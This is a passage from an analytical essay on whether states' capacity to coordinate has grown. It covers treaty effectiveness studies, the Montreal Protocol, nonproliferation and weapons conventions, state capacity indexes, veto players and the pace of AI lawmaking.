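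Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* presents a much bleaker assessment, which Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater published in *Nature* in 2025. They see "activity without progress", with many meetings and decisions but little effect on the environment. They think states designed many of these treaties for more manageable problems and have not given them enough resources to keep up as the problems have grown. If so, states' capacity to coordinate appears to be declining partly because the problems are getting harder.

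### What the Global Cooperation Barometer measures

The World Economic Forum's *The Global Cooperation Barometer 2026* (2026), produced with the consultancy McKinsey & Company, is an attempt to measure cooperation across all fields. It combines 41 indicators, covering 2012 to 2024, in five groups: trade and capital, innovation and technology, climate and nature, health, and peace and security. The Forum sets every indicator to 1 in 2020, adjusts it for the size of the economy or population where possible, and inverts harmful measures such as war deaths so that a rise always means improvement. It averages the indicators within each group and gives the five groups equal weight.

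The overall score for 2024 was almost the same as in previous years, but peacekeeping, multilateral resolutions and health aid had each fallen by more than 20 per cent since 2019. According to the Forum's summary, every security indicator was below its pre-pandemic level, although according to its security chapter this was true of "almost every" one.

The flat overall score is hard to interpret because 16 of the 41 indicators measure outcomes, such as life expectancy, rather than cooperation. The Forum acknowledges that factors other than cooperation affect these outcomes. It gives each group of indicators one index for actions and one for outcomes, and seems to average the two, which would make outcomes half of the score. If actions then fell by 10 per cent and outcomes rose by 10 per cent, the score would not change.

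The health measures as a group held steady even though aid for health fell by 6 per cent in 2024, because people were living longer and fewer children were dying, partly as a result of the pandemic ending. The technology group includes the price of lithium-ion batteries, which can fall without any agreement between countries if one of them builds better factories.

Many of the other 25 indicators have little to do with collective action problems either. Trade in computer services grows when buyers and sellers both gain, and the number of international students grows when students and universities both gain. Neither requires anyone to hold back and trust a rival to do the same.

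The security group has the opposite flaw, since it mixes capacity with difficulty. One of its indicators is the number of UN Security Council resolutions divided by the number of conflicts. The Council passed 50 resolutions in 2023 and 46 in 2024, a modest fall, but the ratio also drops whenever a new war breaks out. A lower ratio could therefore mean that the Council has become worse at preventing wars, or that it is as capable as before but has more wars to deal with.

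The Forum also asked 171 members of its expert councils about 2025, and 85 per cent thought the world was less cooperative than in 2024. The flat score ends in 2024, so it is consistent with their answers. The experts may also have been thinking of the large multilateral institutions, where the Forum's data show the steepest declines.

### Field by field

Arms control has deteriorated the most. New START, the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia, allowed each side up to 1,550 deployed warheads and let each inspect the other's forces. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to stay within the limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to them for another year if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor in force. Because it was bilateral, neither its signing in 2010 nor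 its expiry changed the count of multilateral treaties.

States have also been leaving the 1997 treaty against landmines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice in 2025, and the treaty had 161 parties in 2026. They left openly, under the treaty's exit clause, because they had come to fear an invasion more than they valued the ban. They may be no less able to cooperate than they were in the 1990s, but they now see keeping the ban as much riskier.

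Peacekeeping has shrunk as well. The number of people deployed on multilateral peace operations fell by more than 40 per cent between 2015 and 2024, according to the World Economic Forum. The Security Council created no new peacekeeping operation after 2014 until it authorised a stabilisation force for Gaza in November 2025. The Global Observatory's *Participation in the Multilateral System Has Held Steady over the Past Decade* (2024) adds that peace agreements have become fewer and less durable. Yet states still work through the UN, whose Human Rights Council passed a record number of resolutions in 2023. Regional groups have also taken over some of the work, including the African Union, which has led the security transition in Somalia.

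The record in health is mixed. After three years of negotiation, members of the World Health Organization adopted the first Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. But the United States did not take part, and it left the organisation in January 2026. Health aid was expected to fall by a further $11 billion in 2025, from $50 billion in 2024, mostly because of American cuts. Other countries can agree on rules without the United States, but they will struggle to replace its funding.

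In environmental policy, states have kept most of what they built between the 1970s and the 1990s but are finding it hard to add more. In August 2025, talks on a treaty against plastic pollution collapsed for the second time, after twelve days without progress on the text, according to Utrecht University. Governments also delayed a plan to cut emissions from shipping. In January 2026, the United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time, and President Trump ordered a withdrawal from 66 international organisations and agreements, including the 1992 climate convention.

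Such departures have some precedent. Pauwelyn and colleagues noted more than a decade earlier that Britain and France had left the UN's agency for industrial development. But a large country's exit from a climate treaty matters more, because the other members then have to decide whether to keep paying for emissions cuts that also benefit the country that left.

Climate finance and trade in clean technology have grown. The World Economic Forum counts this as cooperation, but attributes much of it to countries wanting cheaper energy and fewer oil imports. If clean power is cheaper, a country gains by switching whatever other countries do. Switching is good for the climate and makes the remaining problem easier, but it does not mean governments have become better at keeping agreements.

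Trade has split into smaller groups. States have signed more than 370 regional trade agreements since 1995, and in September 2025 fourteen small and medium-sized economies started a partnership to keep trade open among themselves. World trade in goods is still growing, though more slowly than the world economy, and it has shifted towards politically closer partners. American imports from China were about a fifth lower in the first seven months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024.

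According to the theory of self-enforcing agreements, small coalitions have an advantage because each member has more reason to punish a cheat. They suit problems members can solve among themselves, such as sharing electricity between neighbouring countries. They help less with climate change or arms races, where the result depends on those outside the group.

In digital technology, states cooperate on rules for some common threats but restrict what they share with rivals. The UN General Assembly adopted a convention against cybercrime in December 2024. Kravik had predicted that such a treaty would attract few states beyond the 79 that voted to begin negotiations. In October 2025, 65 states gathered in Hanoi for the signing ceremony. The United States is not a party to the convention.

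Controls on advanced chips and other frontier technologies have expanded, especially between the United States and China. Both countries have formed new partnerships on AI and data centres with friendly countries rather than with each other. These partnerships may help their members coordinate, but they can also strengthen two rival blocs without giving either a reason to slow down.

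## Do treaties, norms and institutions change what states do?

The decline in new treaties matters only if treaties change what states do. Researchers have tested whether they do in hundreds of studies, often by comparing countries that joined a treaty with those that did not.

### The evidence across fields

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest review of this research. The team went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that estimated a treaty's effects statistically (Steven Hoffman in *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Democracy Without Borders). Only about 82 gave enough detail to combine, and the team analysed 53 treaties (co-author Mathieu Poirier in *Do International Treaties Work?*, Nautilus).

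The studies measured different outcomes, such as trade flows, child labour and pollution. To compare them, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). If a treaty appears to cut pollution by 10 per cent, with a standard error of 5, Z is 2, roughly the point at which researchers stop attributing a result to chance. A cut of 1 per cent with a standard error of 0.5 also gives a Z of 2. Z therefore measures how clearly an effect differs from zero, not how large it is. More data usually means a smaller standard error, so a small effect on trade, which is measured extensively, can have a higher Z than a large effect on something governments rarely measure.

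Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In the other five fields (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime affairs and security), the team found no significant effect in the intended direction. Some studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them. They also write that many treaties in these fields have either not worked or not had enough rigorous study, which is a weaker claim than their title.

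The team compared four ways of holding members to account: enforcement (such as financial sanctions or expulsion), complaint procedures, oversight and transparency. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better outcomes. Before seeing the results, the team had announced in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* that it would compare treaties by field and by enforcement.

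The finding bears on an older dispute about compliance. Some scholars thought that states break treaties mostly because the wording is unclear or they lack the means to comply, and recommended better ways of settling disputes, financial help and more transparency. Downs and colleagues criticised them as too optimistic and replied that more demanding treaties need stronger punishments. In their model, two states would charge each other tariffs of 100 per cent without an agreement. A threat to retaliate for two periods is enough to support a 5 per cent cut, but even a threat to retaliate forever supports a cut of only about 37 per cent.

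The review favours Downs and colleagues, with two reservations. Nobody can punish cheating they haven't detected, so oversight may be necessary even if it achieves nothing alone. Negotiators also tend to add enforcement to deeper treaties, meaning those that require larger changes. In one set of environmental agreements, the correlation between depth and enforcement was 0.74. Treaties with enforcement may therefore show larger effects partly because they required larger changes.

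Studies also found the largest effects when they measured from a treaty's signing, much smaller ones when they measured from ratification, and none when they measured from its entry into force. Hoffman takes this to suggest that treaties work by persuading governments during the negotiations. But it could also mean that governments sign when they are about to change their behavior anyway.

### States choose which treaties to join

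A treaty can look effective without changing what states do, because the states that sign it may be those that would have complied anyway. Researchers call this the selection problem. For example, if 80 of 100 states have no interest in nuclear weapons and sign a ban, while the 20 that want them stay out and build bombs, every signatory will comply even though the ban has changed nothing.

Selection can also make a useful treaty look harmful. Suppose a treaty pays heavy polluters to clean up. Its members cut their emissions from 100 units each to 70, while cleaner countries stay out and emit 40 each. The average member still emits far more than the average non-member. Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing each country with its own past, but they will still understate the treaty's effect if governments start cutting emissions before they join, or if the treaty also leads non-members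 to cut theirs, for example by making a clean technology cheaper. If nearly every state has joined, few non-members are left for comparison.

Most researchers expect that selection more often makes treaties look more effective than they are than hides their effects. Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, tested whether the usual statistical methods correct for this. They took 94 analyses from 16 earlier studies of outcomes that have little to do with trade, such as torture and literacy, and added to each a variable for membership in the World Trade Organization or its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. By chance, membership should have appeared to matter in about 10 per cent of the analyses. It appeared to matter in 34 per cent, and the most common corrections did not lower that rate. Membership in a convention on trade in endangered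 species appeared to matter about as often, and seemed to make political instability 43 per cent less likely.

This is a reason to distrust some of the review's more positive findings. Poirier and Hoffman report that two of the largest social benefits in the review were less child labour and easier migration, which studies linked to GATT. Chaudoin and colleagues repeatedly found spurious effects on outcomes of this sort. They did not test effects on trade itself, so their result gives less reason to doubt the main finding on trade treaties.

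If selection usually makes treaties look more effective than they are, the lack of measurable effects in the other fields is more discouraging than it looks. Human rights may be an exception, if governments with bad records are especially keen to sign. Averages over 53 treaties also cannot show how effective treaties change behaviour, which is easier to see in individual cases.

### The Montreal Protocol

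The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. *Facts and figures on ozone protection*, from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), reports that the protocol's 198 parties have phased out 99 per cent of these substances, or about 1.8 million tonnes weighted by the harm each does to ozone. UNEP's *Success in the making* (2012) reports that developing countries had cut their consumption by more than 87 per cent by 2011.

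The quantity of ozone-depleting chemicals is a better measure of what states did than the size of the ozone hole, which depends heavily on the weather. The hole was unusually small in 2025 and the largest in a decade in 2026. In The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), the ozone researcher Paul Newman estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

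Members of the Montreal Protocol may not trade CFCs with countries outside it. Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* explains that this was meant to stop manufacturers from moving their factories to such countries. The ban also hurts outsiders more as more countries join. If a country saves 10 by staying out but loses 0.2 for every member that won't trade with it, then with 40 members it loses 8 and stays out. With 60 members it would lose 12, so it joins, which increases the loss the next country would face by staying out.

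Poorer countries wanted cheap refrigeration and had done little to cause the problem. The treaty's members gave them extra time and in 1990 created a fund to help pay for the change. China and India, which had stayed out, joined within two years. Contributions had reached nearly $5.1 billion by May 2023. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that developing countries have phased out 510,094 weighted tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals since 1991.

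Ozone was also an unusually easy problem. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter. These companies could develop substitutes and stood to profit from selling them once governments banned CFCs. Rich countries also had a lot to gain. The US Environmental Protection Agency expects the treaty to prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born before 2100.

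With gains this large, countries might have acted without a treaty. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the early cuts were roughly what countries would have made voluntarily. That is plausible for the first version of the treaty, which required rich countries to cut CFCs by half, but much less so for the complete phase-out members adopted in 1990 or for the cuts in developing countries that the fund helped pay for.

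The treaty's exemptions also suggest that the restrictions themselves made a difference. Negotiators exempted chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because they expected this use to decline and only about 0.5 per cent to leak. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study which found that this use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. The study also found that about 3.6 per cent now leaks, enough to delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years. Countries cut the uses that the treaty restricted, while this exempt use more than doubled. The comparison isn't perfect, since factories need some of the exempt chemicals to make CFC substitutes.

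There was also at least one serious violation. After 2012, air-monitoring stations detected a rise in emissions of a type of CFC that countries had reported they no longer made. Scientists traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions fell again once the discovery became public. Stopping cost China little, because the violators were foam manufacturers trying to save money.

### Inspections in return for nuclear technology

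Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, the five states that had tested nuclear weapons kept them but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members gave up the right to build such weapons and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology.

IAEA inspectors check each country's accounts of its nuclear material and use cameras and seals to make sure none goes missing. For material that could go almost directly into a bomb, they aim to notice a loss within about a month, so that other states have time to respond before a weapon is ready.

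In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine countries have them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it in 2003. The Washington think tank CSIS points out in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections.

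Kennedy's fear is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaty, since he may have overestimated how many governments wanted a bomb. The United States protected some, such as West Germany and Japan, and in the 1970s it pushed others, including South Korea and Taiwan, to abandon weapons programmes. Both superpowers wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, because this preserved their own lead.

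Statistical studies disagree on whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) reduces proliferation. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* counts thirteen studies. Six found that the treaty was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most careful attempt to account for selection, the possibility that countries less interested in nuclear weapons were more likely to join. They estimated how likely each country was to join, then compared members with non-members that were similar in this and other respects. The estimated yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 1.14 per cent for members and 6.65 per cent for non-members.

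A factor missing from the data would need a large influence to reverse this result. One such factor could be how much a government wants a bomb, which it has good reason to hide. Still, the treaty could plausibly restrain even governments that do want one. A leader who wants a bomb but inherits membership from an earlier government must either cheat while inspectors are present or expel them, which warns other states.

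The treaty's failures show that inspectors can miss cheating and that finding it may not be enough to stop it. Iraq was a member when it ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s. Inspectors visited only the sites Iraq had declared, and they did not learn how far the programme had got until after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA introduced a stronger agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but countries can decline to sign it.

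In 1992 inspectors discovered that North Korea's account of its plutonium was inaccurate. Other states tried negotiations, fuel deliveries and later sanctions, but North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. A war to stop it would have put millions of people in Seoul at risk, so the threat of force was not very credible. In Iran's case, other states did use force. In June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites the same month.

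### Two weapons bans, one with inspections

The treaties banning chemical and biological weapons come close to a natural experiment on the effect of inspections. Each forbids a whole class of weapons, and nearly every state has joined both, but only the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| **In force since** | 1997 | 1975 |
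| **Inspections** | Routine, by a permanent organisation | None |
| **Declared stocks** | About 72,000 tonnes, all destroyed by July 2023 | No binding system for declaring stocks or checking their destruction |
| **Worst known violation** | Syria's repeated chemical attacks on its own people | A large secret Soviet weapons programme |

Inspectors watched eight countries destroy their chemical weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States and Russia, which held well over 90 per cent of the total, missed the final deadline of 2012 by years, but they finished. This is strong evidence that the convention had some effect, although both countries had come to see the weapons as old, dangerous to store and of little military use.

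Inspections did not prevent every violation. Syria joined the convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. It had kept some back, and international investigators found that its forces used sarin again in 2017. In 2018 attackers poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, with a nerve agent that the Soviet Union had developed. Britain blamed Russia. Months earlier, inspectors had certified that Russia's declared stocks were destroyed. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another country, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

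The Soviet Union helped create the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the site, and Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992.

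Negotiators worked until 2001 on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States then rejected their draft, arguing that inspections would miss cheats while exposing commercial and defence secrets. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that members would only need to clarify that the existing convention requires companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, but considers consensus doubtful even on that.

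Comparing the chemical and biological weapons conventions does not isolate the effect of inspections, since the biological convention lacks them partly because they would work badly. A chemical arsenal fills warehouses, whereas a laboratory that makes vaccines can also grow pathogens. Judged by battlefield use rather than secret programmes, the biological ban seems to have done better. Investigators have confirmed chemical attacks by a member state, but no biological attack by one. The most likely reason is that germs act slowly and can infect the attacker's own side, which makes them unattractive to most armies. The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that, without inspections, a great power could run an enormous illegal programme for almost two decades before others could prove it.

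### The taboo on using nuclear weapons

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes much of this restraint to a norm, the "nuclear taboo", under which leaders see any use of these weapons as illegitimate. A simpler explanation is that leaders fear retaliation.

Wars against enemies without nuclear weapons can help separate the two explanations, because fear of the enemy's own bombs cannot explain restraint in them. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan, both without using nuclear weapons. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982, so its leaders evidently did not expect a nuclear response.

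States may also refrain from using nuclear weapons for reasons other than a norm. Scientists who advised the US government in the 1960s concluded that nuclear weapons would be of little military use against scattered forces in Vietnam, and that using them might lead the Soviet Union or China to supply some to the other side. A leader may also worry about setting a precedent that others will follow. The best evidence for a norm would therefore be a leader who thought a nuclear attack would work, feared no retaliation, and still refused because of how others would judge it.

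Private records from 1953 contain something close to this. While considering atomic weapons for the war in Korea, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo on using such weapons. They wanted more freedom to act, so they had no reason to invent the obstacle. But the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb by then, so retaliation was possible.

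The American public seems less averse to using nuclear weapons than the word "taboo" implies. In a 2013 study, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans how the United States should destroy a terrorist laboratory. About half preferred a nuclear strike when it was described as twice as likely to succeed as a conventional one. If voters would accept nuclear use, restraint probably depends more on officials and the expected reaction abroad than on public opinion.

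This evidence suggests that the norm has given states more to lose by using nuclear weapons, even against countries that cannot retaliate. But no leader is known to have passed up a nuclear attack that would clearly have won a major war, so nobody knows whether the norm is strong enough to prevent one.

### What the successes shared

Some of the conditions behind these successes were features of the problems themselves. Restraint was fairly easy because companies had substitutes for CFCs, many states had allies with nuclear weapons, and armies had lost interest in nerve gas. A few companies or governments also controlled most of what the treaties restricted. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* notes that some scholars consider ozone a "benign" problem for the European Community, which would explain why its members met their targets so quickly. By contrast, disputes over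 salt in shared rivers are hard to settle because countries upstream and downstream want different things.

Others depended on capacity. States had to raise money for the ozone fund, train inspectors, and agree to restrict trade with countries that had not joined. They also had to be willing to tighten the rules later, as they did for CFCs in 1990 and for nuclear inspections in 1997.

Nuclear material is easier to detect because it gives off radiation, but somebody still has to build the instruments and negotiate access. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors distinguished a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside by measuring the neutron emissions from their warheads. Biological research offers no comparably simple signal.

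Governments can also make a coordination problem easier to solve by paying for research into substitutes, which makes restraint cheaper. They have found it much harder to punish a powerful state. The penalties that brought small countries into the Montreal Protocol would have done little to stop the Soviet biological programme, even if other governments could have proved that it existed.

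## Has coordination within countries improved or stagnated?

Coordination within a country affects whether it can solve its own collective action problems, such as containing a disease. It also affects whether other countries can rely on its promises, because people inside the country have to approve and carry out the treaties its government negotiates. Most governments have become better at carrying out decisions since the 1970s. There is much less sign of improvement since 2000, and in some rich democracies, above all the United States, reaching decisions seems to have become harder.

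### Bargaining abroad and at home

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a "two-level game", in which a government bargains with foreign governments and with its own legislature, parties and interest groups at the same time. Suppose countries A and B are negotiating a cut in emissions that both will make. B insists on at least 20 per cent. A's president would accept up to 40, but A's constitution requires two thirds of the senate to consent, and more than a third of senators refuse to go above 15. Both governments would accept 30 per cent, but A cannot ratify it. If A needed only a simple majority, and most senators would accept 25, a deal between 20 and 25 per cent would be possible.

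Putnam called the range of deals a country would ratify its "win-set". A small win-set can help a country bargain, because B cannot hold out for 40 if it knows that A's senate will stop at 25, but it also makes failure to reach a deal more likely. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that set no limits for developing countries. The United States signed such a treaty, the Kyoto Protocol, the next year, but President Clinton never sent it to the Senate. Presidents now send the Senate fewer treaties than they once did.

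A ratified treaty still needs officials who can carry it out. *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (Hanson and Sigman 2021) cites a study by Wade Cole, who argued that administrative capacity helps states enforce human rights treaties, while other kinds of state capacity do not.

### Can governments carry out what they decide?

Hanson and Sigman define state capacity as the ability to perform a state's core functions: defence, internal order, basic administration and infrastructure, and raising revenue. Nobody can observe this directly, so they estimated it from 21 indicators, including tax revenue, how often a country holds a census, and expert ratings of how impartially officials apply the law. Countries lack data for some indicators, but the method can still estimate their capacity from the rest. They tried to separate the capacity to tax, to coerce and to administer, but the data supported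 only a single score.

The scores cover 1960 to 2015, and most countries scored higher in 2015 than in 1975. Uganda, Bolivia and Rwanda gained the most, while Somalia, Libya, Venezuela and Syria had some of the largest declines. According to Our World in Data's *State Capacity*, scores rose in every major region and income group. Many of the gains were in countries that started low, but some that started high, such as Germany, also improved.

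The scores also predict outcomes that were not used to build them. In one experiment, researchers mailed ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries to see how many would be returned. Hanson and Sigman found that, among countries with similar incomes, those scoring one point higher on capacity returned 21 percentage points more of the letters on average. One point is roughly the gap between an average country and a strong one.

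Hanson and Sigman deliberately left how governments make decisions out of their index, so it isn't good evidence about whether states can pass laws, though it is good evidence about whether they can carry them out. A country can score highly because its officials are honest and its tax office works, even if its legislature is deadlocked.

For the years after 2015, the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators are the broadest source. They combine 35 surveys and expert assessments of how people perceive governance in more than 200 economies. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) explains that the old method set the world average to zero every year, so it could not show whether governance was improving worldwide. Under the revised method, the average for government effectiveness (public services, the civil service and policymaking) rose until about 2016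 and slipped slightly after 2020.

About 65 per cent of economies had a higher effectiveness score in 2024 than in 2004, but most of the changes were within the margin of error. Across all six of the Bank's dimensions, about 7 per cent of economies clearly improved and 6 per cent clearly declined. When a source publishes no new figures in a year, the Bank reuses the old ones so that the gap does not make a country's score jump.

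The Berggruen Governance Index suggests that state capacity has plateaued. Democracy News Alliance's *Global Governance Report Highlights Future Shock Risks as Democratic Accountability Slips* (2026) reports that the average state capacity score across 145 countries went from 48 points in 2000 to 49 in 2023, with 56 countries rising and 57 falling. Over the same years, the score for public goods such as health and education rose from 58 to 69, and it improved in 135 countries. Rising living standards are therefore poor evidence of rising state capacity, since people's lives can improve for decades without it.

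These findings are compatible if most of the growth in capacity came before the 2000s, though the indexes also define capacity differently. Since then, countries that started near the top seem to have had the worst trend. The *2026 Berggruen Governance Index* (Berggruen Institute, 2026) reports that only Jamaica joined the group of strong democratic states after 2000, while Argentina, Botswana, Hungary, Poland and Hong Kong left it. An earlier edition, summarised in UCLA's *Report finds declines in accountability among U.S., Asian governments since 2000*, found that the American score for quality of government was still far above average but had fallen about as much as Haiti's.

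Other indexes show a milder decline in rich countries. The World Justice Project's 2026 index of the rule of law fell in 17 of 31 countries in the European Union, its close trading partners and North America. But Curierul Național's *România se clasează pe locul 45 din 143* (2026) reports that Canada, Britain and most EU members saw no significant change. In Africa, the Mo Ibrahim Foundation's *2026 Ibrahim Index of African Governance* (2026) finds that governance was slightly better in 2025 than in 2016, thanks to gains in economic opportunity and human development. The rule of law, however, got worse for more than 80 per cent of the population.

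The growth is much larger over a century. The economist Thomas Piketty found that before the First World War, taxes were less than a tenth of national income in the United States, Britain, France and Sweden. By 1980 they were between about 30 and 55 per cent, and the share has changed little since. Governments that collect this much need to know who lives where and what they earn, so they built registers and statistical offices. Once a state can tax heavily, how much it taxes is mostly a political choice, so the levelling off does not prove that capacity stopped growing.

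### Signs of stagnation in established democracies

The case for stagnation rests mainly on the United States. In 1964, 77 per cent of Americans said they trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time, compared with around 20 per cent in the 2020s. The share of Americans who say that most people can be trusted fell from 46 per cent in 1972 to about a third in 2018. In Denmark, however, that share rose from about half in the early 1980s to about three quarters in the late 2010s, so old democracies do not always lose trust.

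Trust seems to matter for collective action. A 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries found fewer Covid-19 infections where people trusted one another and their government. Pandemic preparedness scores did not predict infections. People may be more willing to stay at home if they trust their neighbours to do the same, although the study could not show that trust caused the lower infection rates.

Trends in polarisation also vary between countries. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro studied twelve rich democracies over four decades, measuring how much more warmly people felt towards their own party than towards others. The gap grew fastest in the United States, grew more slowly in five other countries and shrank in six.

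The US Congress passed more than 1,000 public laws in 1955–56 and fewer than 300 in 2023–24. Counting laws has the same weakness as counting treaties, since Congress now packs many measures into a few enormous bills. The political scientist Sarah Binder has a better measure, the share of prominent issues on which Congress fails to act. That share reached almost three quarters in 2011–12, far above its level in the late 1940s. Her measure accounts for the number of issues on the agenda, but not for their difficulty.

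Public projects have become slower and more expensive too. Leah Brooks and Zachary Liscow found that the United States spent more than three times as much per mile of interstate highway in the 1980s as in the 1960s, after adjusting for inflation. Wages and material prices explained little of the increase. Brooks and Liscow suspect that citizens had gained more power to object, and that builders paid for detours, noise walls and delays to satisfy them. In the 2010s, federal agencies took four and a half years on average to complete a full environmental review. Spain and South Korea build subways for a small fraction of what New York pays, so a country can be rich and democratic without having such high costs.

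### Why more vetoes mean less change

George Tsebelis, another political scientist, attributes deadlock to veto players, the people or bodies whose agreement is needed to change a policy. Deadlock can therefore occur even when everyone involved is competent. In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president must all agree, unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override the president. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. In Britain, a prime minister with a solid majority faces far fewer obstacles.

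Suppose policies lie on a scale from 0 to 100, each party prefers whatever is closest to its ideal, and two parties must both agree to any change. Current policy is at 20. If the parties' ideals are 40 and 60, both prefer any policy between 20 and 60 to the current one. If their ideals are 10 and 90, one party wants a lower number and the other a higher one, so nothing changes. The number of veto players is the same in both cases, but polarisation has removed every possible deal. Adding a third veto player with an ideal between the other two would make no difference.

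Tsebelis therefore predicts that policy will change least where there are many veto players with widely differing preferences. In 1999 he tested this on labour laws in fifteen West European countries and found that coalitions of ideologically distant parties passed fewer important laws. The theory fits the United States well, because its constitution has changed little since the 1950s while its parties have moved apart. It also fits Brooks and Liscow's suspicion about highways, if a resident who can delay a project for years in court has something close to a veto.

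Veto players make a country's promises to other countries more credible, because a promise that was hard to make is also hard to withdraw. President Obama joined the Paris Agreement without a Senate vote, and later presidents left it, rejoined it and left it again. A government with few checks can sign agreements quickly, but its partners have more reason to worry that it won't keep them.

Checks on governments are weakening in many countries. The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg asks experts on each country to rate its institutions and adjusts for differences in how strictly they judge. Democracy Without Borders reports that V-Dem counted 44 countries becoming more autocratic in 2025 and 18 becoming more democratic. The first group includes the United States, Britain and Italy (V-Dem Institute, 2026). These ratings of democracy do not measure state capacity, and a leader unchecked by courts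 and the legislature may get more done, but can also abandon an agreement more easily.

### Does action in a crisis count?

Deadlocked governments can move fast in an emergency. On 29 September 2008, two weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the US House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion rescue of the financial system. Share prices fell almost 9 per cent that day, and four days later the House passed a revised version. In March 2020, Congress approved about $2.2 trillion in pandemic relief within two weeks of the president declaring an emergency, with the Senate voting 96 to 0. That July, EU governments agreed to borrow €750 billion together, although several of them had long opposed joint borrowing.

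This capacity arguably existed all along, since Congress had the same members and rules in February 2020 as in March.

Tsebelis's model suggests a different reading. Take the polarised parties at 10 and 90, who were stuck at 20, and suppose a crisis makes current policy so bad that it is effectively at 0. Both parties now prefer anything up to 20, and they can agree within days. The crisis made agreement easier by making inaction worse for everyone, but it did not make the parties better at coordinating. In this example they still can't get beyond 20, where they started, so they repair the damage but do not prevent the next crisis. Something similar happened after the pandemic. In 2021 the White House proposed a $65 billion plan to prepare for future ones, and Congress never funded most of it.

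Crisis action counts as current capacity, but only for problems that resemble those crises. In 2008 and 2020 the harm was visible and immediate, and governments could borrow the money instead of immediately taking it from anyone. They could also still recover after acting late. A government that acts only after the first disaster can handle bank failures, but not a danger whose first disaster is irreversible.

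### How long it takes to make AI law

AI law allows a more direct measurement, because proposals and final votes have dates.

| Law | Proposed | Final approval | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU data protection regulation** | January 2012 | April 2016 | 4 years 3 months |
| **EU AI Act** | April 2021 | May 2024 | 3 years 1 month |
| **EU Digital Services Act** | December 2020 | October 2022 | 1 year 10 months |
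| **California's frontier AI law (SB 53)** | January 2025 | September 2025 | 9 months |
| **EU Covid certificate** | March 2021 | June 2021 | 3 months |

The EU took less time over the AI Act than over its data protection rules, but more than over the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, so these laws show no clear trend in its speed. AI developed much faster than the EU legislated. Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* cites an estimate that the compute used to train AI models has grown four- to fivefold every year. At that rate, it grew 70- to 140-fold while the EU was working on the Act. ChatGPT appeared partway through, and negotiators had to write rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal had barely considered. The Centre blames the EU's layers of national and regional institutions for slowing lawmaking, and expects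 the Act to be hard to amend. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying some of the Act's main obligations, on high-risk uses of AI, by up to 16 months.

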